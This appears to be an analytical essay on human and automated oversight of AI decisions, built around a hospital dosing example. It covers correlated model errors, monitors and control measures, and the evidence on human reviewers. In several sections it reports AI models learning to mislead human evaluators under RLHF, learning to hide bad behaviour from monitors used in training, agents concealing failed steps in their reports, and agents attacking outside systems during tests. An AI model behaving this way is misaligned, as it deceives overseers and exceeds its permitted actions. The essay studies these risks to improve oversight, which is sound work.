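No single safeguard catches every error, so a second should catch some that the first misses. Shah and colleagues use this reasoning in their plan for misaligned AI. Their first line of defence is to train a model that behaves as intended, and their second uses measures such as monitoring and access control to limit the harm if training fails. A check before the decision can also serve as a second layer, as long as its faults differ from those of the first.

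Suppose one layer misses 20 percent of errors and another misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 6 percent (0.20 × 0.30). If every error that escapes the first layer also escapes the second, both miss 20 percent, and the second layer adds nothing. Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation φ between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. Writing a and b for the two miss rates:

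share missed by both = ab + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For a correlation of 0.39, this gives 0.06 + 0.39 × 0.183 ≈ 0.13. Of 1,000 wrong doses, the two layers would let through 60 if their misses were independent, about 130 at this correlation, and 200 if the misses coincided. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often the two layers make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

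The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which allows an estimate of how many independent judges the panel was worth:

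9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as its best member's 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

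Choosing models from different companies made little difference. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. One of these pairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the sentence pairs in the test were ambiguous, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a separate test with definite answers.

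Other research finds similar overlap. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. That figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it can't be used in the two-layer formula. The more accurate models in the study had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models improve. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

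These findings weaken the case for a second model, but models with overlapping errors can still make different ones. Lu and colleagues found that a checker from a different model family helped more than one from the same family, and that the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

Song's experiment tested what a different model can add to review, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model.

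Song is the sole author of this preprint, and the records of the same-model reviews omit the model's raw replies. Song excluded one run because its findings might not have been real model output. Even if the results are taken at face value, the mixed pair missed more than 40 percent of the errors.

A judge model may accept another model's wrong answer because the two share a blind spot or because the judge is lenient with every model. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images, separates these explanations by comparing how readily a model accepts its own wrong answers and those of other models, without telling it which are its own. A hospital may be able to correct leniency with a stricter threshold, but a shared blind spot calls for a different judge.

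A different kind of check may be more useful than another vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal. In the larger of its two tests, this made the panel more accurate without measurably increasing the number of effective votes. All of the improvement came from close votes, where changing one vote could change the result. Only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were that close, so a single vote could not have corrected the rest. A fixed rule with the power to block an output can overturn even a unanimous mistake.

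### Whether people fail differently

If models tend to fail together, a person might be a better second layer of oversight than another model. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people and AI systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses. The DeepMind fact-checking study supports this for one task, since sending the AI's least confident cases to people gave better results than using people or the AI alone.

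Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But the estimate uses labels drawn from the pooled answers of 100 people, so it can't show whether ten pharmacists who trained at the same hospital would make the same mistakes. It also compares people only with one another, while the value of having a person check a model depends on whether the person makes the same mistakes as the model.

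The results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that overlap. The AI was wrong on 31.1 percent of the questions, and the pooled human answers were wrong on 50.1 percent. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 percent, so both were wrong on about 22 percent:

31.1 − 8.9 = 22.2

Independent errors would have overlapped on about 16 percent (0.311 × 0.501). The correlation is roughly 0.29, lower than Kohli's average for two models but well above zero. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different tasks and some questions were hard for everyone.

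People and the AI differed most clearly on deception. In sabotage scenarios, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. This difference supports the argument, though the study tested only one model. But a human layer may weaken as models improve, because people find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, motivating them then costs more.

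### A check outside the model's training

If a check plays no part in training, the model has had no chance to learn tricks that satisfy it, so a good result should be better evidence of quality than it would be if the check had been used in training. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the AI system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

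*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the 2024 study described earlier, tested the effects of training that rewards models for human approval. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy.

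In the programming task, the evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After this training, the model wrote programs that were partly wrong but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

This seems to support keeping the check out of training, but it also suggests that doing so may not be enough. The reward came from automatic substitutes for human judgment, yet the effect carried over to human evaluators who had taken no part in the training. Even if a particular pharmacist's verdicts are kept out of training, the model may already have learned to win approval from people who judge in much the same way.

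Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious faults in the code for the reading task. The system that gave the reward never received the story, and the model received so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

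The critics reran one of the three experiments with a newer model, the full story and some other changes. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments. In their rerun, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50 percent. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but training on human feedback can still reward misleading people, as the critics accept.

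The rerun also suggests that a better check would use evidence that was missing from the training reward, such as the patient's laboratory result and the label's table, because that makes it harder to satisfy by style alone. Misleading answers seem most likely to win a reward when whoever gives it can't verify the facts. Judging only whether an answer looks competent offers much less protection, since earlier training may have rewarded answers for looking competent.

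### How the pressure comes back

An organisation can recreate the pressure without any training if it uses the check to select outputs. Suppose the hospital's program asks the model for a new answer whenever the dosing software rejects one. Lu and colleagues show that as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the accuracy of the answers the check accepts. That accuracy is 90 percent in the earlier example, and further attempts will not raise it.

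With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the software accepts 62 answers, of which 6 are wrong, and a pharmacist can deal with the other 38 questions. With unlimited attempts, all 100 questions eventually get an accepted answer, so the pharmacist sees none of them. About 10 of those answers are wrong if the questions are equally difficult.

Hard questions make this worse. Suppose the model gets a particular question right only 5 percent of the time, while the software still accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then:

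(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

Repeated rejection was a sign that the model couldn't answer the question, but the program discarded that information and kept trying until an answer passed. Sending the case to a person after two or three failed attempts would preserve it.

Training the vendor's next model on the pharmacists' approvals can have a more lasting effect, because whatever led hurried pharmacists to approve an output may become more common. If the vendor only chooses to release the version with the highest approval rate, the effect is similar but weaker.

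Refusing to share any records would also have a drawback, because the pharmacists' corrections show where the model needs to improve. A hospital could share doses that it has confirmed against the patient's record and withhold the approvals. It could also withhold the results of a separate audit from the vendor, so that at least one measure stays out of training. These steps would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a model trained on corrections may improve mainly on the mistakes that reviewers notice.

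### Authority apart from accuracy

All five arguments are about preventing errors or harm, so they would be much weaker if AI systems became more accurate than any person or combination of checks. That change would not much weaken another claim, that a person should have authority over certain decisions even if this doesn't improve accuracy or reduces it somewhat.

The argument is that when a decision affects a person's body, freedom or livelihood, that person is entitled to deal with somebody who can give reasons, reconsider and take responsibility. That somebody must be able to act before the decision takes effect, because afterwards they may only be able to apologise or compensate. In the dosing case, the patient has the strongest claim to authority. She may refuse cefepime even if every calculation supports giving it, and software should not correct her refusal as though it were a mistake.

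The claim about authority doesn't require people's judgments to be more reliable, because somebody can be entitled to make a decision and still make it badly. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues points out that a verdict isn't right merely because a person gave it, since people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection.

The difficulty with human authority is that the human's mistakes may harm other people. If software gets 95 of 100 decisions right and a physician gets 90, leaving all of them to the physician means five more wrong decisions, and the patients might reasonably prefer the software. A defender of human authority can answer that the physician is free to follow the software's advice, and that patients should often have a say in how far the physician relies on it. The case for human authority is also much weaker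 for calculating a dose than for deciding whether a frail patient should have an aggressive treatment, which depends partly on what the patient values.

The person has real authority only if they know what they are deciding, know the alternatives and can refuse without penalty, and if others can identify who is responsible. Signing an order without reading it doesn't meet these conditions. But the claim doesn't require the person to calculate the dose, check every output or outperform the software. For example, a physician could authorise software to adjust doses for kidney function under a standing order and keep the power to withdraw that order. The claim also doesn't imply that human authority makes patients safer, so a hospital that accepts it still needs a reliable way to catch wrong doses.

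## Arguments against relying on oversight before the decision

Reviewers with enough time, evidence and authority can still fail to improve decisions. Critics of oversight at this stage raise six main objections. Some are reasons to remove the human reviewer in certain settings, while others are only reasons to add safeguards.

### The reviewer may add nothing or do harm

Suppose software gets 95 of 100 doses right, and a physician who can overrule it corrects one wrong dose but replaces four correct doses with wrong ones. Only 92 doses are then right, so the patients would have been better off without the review.

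Experiments suggest that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's language models. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

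In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, teams of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

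The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for, screened and extracted data from 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. Human-AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have made extraction errors, and individual results varied so much that the average poorly predicts the result at any one hospital. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance.

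These averages don't show what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a hospital most needs its reviewers. Several trials have therefore given physicians wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detailed figures for the mammogram study described earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

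| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions and told the radiologists that a new AI product had produced them. A hospital would probably not keep a real tool that was wrong on 30 percent of images, but the table shows that experience gives only partial protection.

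Training in the use of AI doesn't give full protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of a model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six answers. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received correct answers. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

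The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a group. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of these an assistant displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

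When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis contained the same mistake in 55.8 percent of consultations where the physician could see its suggestion, compared with 38.8 percent where the physician couldn't. Most of the apparent deference may therefore be mistakes the physicians would have made anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

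Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw the model's reasoning were no better protected against its biased answers, although that estimate is very imprecise.

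Defenders of human review can point out that wrong advice does little damage overall if it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 of those 120 met the strict definition of harm from adopting an error, or about 2 in every 1,000 assisted readings. Improvements were more common than losses.

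Better displays may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT answers, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The three models may share ChatGPT's mistakes, however, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

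Reviewers can also do worse than an AI alone even when they have something to add to its output. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored lower than those of many AI systems alone. The physicians had left out many of the model's good suggestions. Had they added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' and the model's. The physicians did worse than the AI because they relied on it too little, and a hospital could fix part of that by requiring a reason for each suggestion a physician leaves out.

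The evidence supports removing a reviewer when the AI is clearly better at the task, the reviewer has no additional information, and a trial shows that review lowers accuracy. It doesn't support removing a reviewer who has relevant information the model lacks, such as a pharmacist who knows that a patient has stopped passing urine.

### The output can persuade its own judge

A language model's output usually includes arguments for its conclusion. If these arguments are more persuasive than those people make, a physician may approve a wrong dose because the argument for it was convincing.

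In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested current models against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than top performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In another, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

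The amount of information seems to explain much of the advantage. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. The limits removed about 4 points of a 14-point effect, so short answers would reduce the problem but not solve it.

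Advice to a professional differs from these conversations in several ways. A physician can check a dose against a label, but questions about policy often have no correct answer. The people in the experiments were members of the public, whereas a physician has training and a duty to the patient. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade people. Knowledge offered only a little protection in the experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

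The amount of information is a closer parallel between the study and a medical consultation. A physician who receives a page of fluent pharmacology can't check every claim in it during a short consultation, even if nobody told the model to persuade. The study therefore gives good reason to worry about long, one-sided answers, but its numbers can't be used to predict how often a physician will accept a wrong dose.

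Another experiment is closer to the dosing case because its questions had right and wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that had been wrong 21 percent. Without this feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the one that had been wrong 48 percent, and people did not learn which kind to trust.

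Jones and colleagues recruited undergraduates for their first experiment, chose questions that people often get wrong, and prohibited outside sources, whereas a pharmacist can open the patient's record. But pharmacists seldom find out whether a dose they approved was wrong, and in that respect they resemble the group without feedback. Planted errors, which airports use to test screeners, would provide some of that feedback.

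The obvious response is to keep the model's arguments from the person who judges its output, for example by having the physician calculate a dose before reading them. Selected evidence also needs care, as the citations in the CORA study showed. Fixed rules avoid the problem entirely, because software that compares a dose with a table isn't affected by persuasive arguments.

### Too many actions and too little time

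*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing single outputs has a structural limit. Its example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent may sort messages, answer routine ones and decline meetings all day without any clear moment of decision like a physician's signature. If it handles 40 messages an hour and a careful check takes one minute, the leader spends 40 minutes of every hour checking, which saves little work compared with answering the messages personally. Reviewing only weekly totals saves time, but by then the agent may already have sent a confidential result to a journalist.

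Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a reviewer would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them, and its exchanges with other software. Agents produce this material faster than people can read it. An agent's report may also be misleading, for example if it conceals a failed step. In several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents attacked outside organisations' computer systems while a test was still running.

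Baum and colleagues propose that people do more work before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down what the agent may do, what it must never do, which values should guide it, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent works within these limits, and afterwards the person inspects the records and revises the limits for the next run. For the correspondence agent, the rules might allow it to schedule meetings with colleagues, prohibit it from sharing unpublished work, and require approval for any reply to a journalist.

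This approach still needs oversight before some decisions, because the rules send some actions to a person for approval. The research leader would approve perhaps two replies a day instead of 300, and could give each one proper attention. That attention matters because reviewers can let dangerous actions through, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

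Limits can also fail. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The leader may forget to mention draft grant applications (specification), or the instructions given to the software may not express what the leader meant (translation). The agent may break a rule it has received (compliance), or the leader may not notice in the records that it did (inspection). Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, since flexibility is the purpose of an agent. Restricting what an agent can do, for instance by giving it no access to unpublished files, is therefore safer than trying to predict every way it might misuse them.

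### Harms that no single case reveals

A reviewer can't detect some harms from a single output, even with unlimited time. Suppose a hiring model recommends rejecting 40 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another, equally qualified group. Each rejection may look defensible, because most applicants have some weakness a manager can point to. An analyst would need about 400 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A manager who reviews 30 applications has little chance of detecting it, however carefully they read.

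Gradual change is also hard to notice one case at a time. If an update raised the dosing model's error rate from 5 to 8 percent, a pharmacist who reviews 20 answers a day would see an average of 1.6 errors instead of one, which is well within ordinary variation. An audit of 2,000 answers would find about 160 errors instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. The same applies to an agent's small decisions. A correspondence agent could have a good reason each time it postpones a student's meeting, but the student may still go a whole term without seeing the supervisor.

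Omissions are a different problem because they can cause harm in a single case without appearing in anything the reviewer reads. A pharmacist can check every sentence of an answer about cefepime and still not notice that the patient also needed a blood test. Wu and colleagues tested models on 100 consultation cases and 1,000 variants, for which specialists had rated thousands of possible actions. Depending on the model, they found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

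The grading software often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. Doing nothing would also have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any model. Wu and colleagues point out, however, that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

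Reviewers can find omissions by writing their own list of necessary actions before reading the model's, or by using a standard checklist for the condition. A second model can also help. In the same study, having one model review another's answer reduced potential harm, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Unfair patterns and gradual drift call for monitoring instead.

### A reviewer who shields the system

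Besides missing harms, reviewers may cause them, because their presence can make a poor system seem acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they give false reassurance, because the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably detect an algorithm's mistakes. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and so never has to settle whether it should use the algorithm at all.

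When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who reviewed the model's output. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to how automation had shaped their task.

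A hospital could easily give a pharmacist 120 of an AI model's orders to approve every hour. If a wrong dose then caused a patient to have a seizure, the record would contain the pharmacist's signature, but not the names of the manager who set the pace or the vendor whose model got the dose wrong.

Green's evidence about policies and Elish's case studies show that this can happen but don't show how often. It is particularly hard to measure whether a nominal reviewer makes an agency more likely to adopt a bad system, because nobody knows what the agency would have done without the reviewer. Defenders of human review can also blame the working conditions and argue that the hospital should give the pharmacist more time instead of abolishing the post.

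Green partly accepts this reply. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned human oversight works before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review the justification. This leaves room for human reviewers but shifts the burden of proof to the agency. A hospital under the same rule would have to show how often its pharmacists catch planted errors before it could cite their signatures as a safeguard.

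Organisations can also assign responsibility according to control. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits should answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. On this view, the manager who designed the pharmacist's queue would also have to explain the seizure.

### Reviewing can erode the skill it needs

Pharmacists learn to recognise a wrong dose by working out many doses themselves. If a model does that work, they get less practice and may become worse at checking the model. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, operators lose more of their skills and awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene.

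New reviewers could be worse off than experienced ones, because a trainee who has always worked with the model may never acquire the skills that an experienced pharmacist can lose. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may gradually lose the ability to notice when a clause has been strategically left out. Better AI could then weaken oversight, because people delegate more work to it.

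Some recent evidence suggests that doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

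Mitchell and colleagues cite other early findings, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity is a very indirect measure of whether somebody can spot a bad argument. The colonoscopy study is more relevant, but it measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they catch its mistakes. None of these results directly shows that a year of reviewing a model's outputs makes professionals catch a smaller share of its errors.

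Practice can slow the decline. *The oversight paradox* recommends that organisations require professionals to work regularly without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. A hospital could have pharmacists calculate one order in ten unaided and then compare their answers with the model's. This would take time, but it would also show whether their skills were declining. Reviewers also keep practising the original task if they judge each case before seeing the model's answer. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters who kept checking facts themselves became more accurate with experience. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers to protect their attention.

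### The case for putting the effort upstream

Because of these problems, some writers conclude that organisations should spend less on reviewing outputs and more on designing systems and monitoring their overall performance. Wu and colleagues expect hospitals to move in this direction because there are too few clinicians to review a very large number of recommendations one by one.

Santoro makes a military version of the argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He argues that human approval is least reliable where many people think it matters most, when lives are at stake, because operators have little time, incomplete information and no chance to reverse a mistake. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so an operator has to look for further signs, such as unusual movements or closeness to a known threat. Santoro argues that if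 those signs are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model, which will apply them more consistently than a tired soldier.

Any rule for such cases has to balance the risk of missing a real attacker against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should settle that balance in advance, since operators under fire will each settle it differently. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of its targets, and stop it if necessary, but they would no longer be the main safeguard against individual errors. Responsibility would extend to the engineers, buyers and commanders, in proportion to what each knew and did. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons already leaves room for this, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring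 a person to approve every use of force.

Critics can object that designers' rules fail in unusual situations. Santoro replies that a single stressed operator is unlikely to do better than a model trained on extensive data. This reply is persuasive only if the operator and the model have the same information, a condition he includes in his argument. An operator who has just heard by radio that a family is fleeing in a white van knows something the designers could not have anticipated. The essay also offers reasoning, not measurements, so it can't show how often operators' interventions save lives or cause deaths.

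Upstream measures such as limits and design reduce the number of errors that reach the final decision, but they too let some through. A badly chosen threshold causes the same mistake in every case, and an operator who watches only for unusual patterns may not recognise one until several strikes have gone wrong. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, testing before deployment can't cover everything that a flexible agent might do.

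Better design also makes each check less likely to find an error. In the earlier dosing example, with a better model the software caught 4 errors in 100 answers instead of 24, so it had to check six times as many answers to catch each one. Good design therefore weakens the case for reviewing every output, but there is still a strong case for reviewing the few in which a remaining error could be fatal.

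### Removing a check or adding to it

An organisation should remove a review step if decisions are better without it. The trials with wrong advice could justify removing a human reviewer from a particular task, and so could Green's argument if the reviewer's only effect is to make a bad system look safe. Persuasion and loss of skill could eventually justify removal too, although a hospital can first try to change how its reviewers work. The arguments about volume and unfair patterns show that a check misses some harms, which is a reason to add limits and monitoring, not to stop pharmacists checking individual doses.

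Most of the six objections apply only to people, who can be persuaded, get tired and lose skills. A fixed dosing rule doesn't have these problems, though it still raises false alarms and managers could still cite it to defend a poor system. The evidence against human reviewers is no reason for a hospital to switch off the rule.

Small trials are weak evidence for removing human reviewers from the most dangerous decisions. Suppose a pharmacist prevents one death in every 10,000 orders but otherwise makes slightly more mistakes than the software. A trial with 260 orders would have less than a 3 percent chance of including an order where the pharmacist prevents a death. It would probably show only the pharmacist's slightly lower accuracy, and a hospital relying on that result could remove the pharmacist without ever learning that the pharmacist had been preventing deaths.
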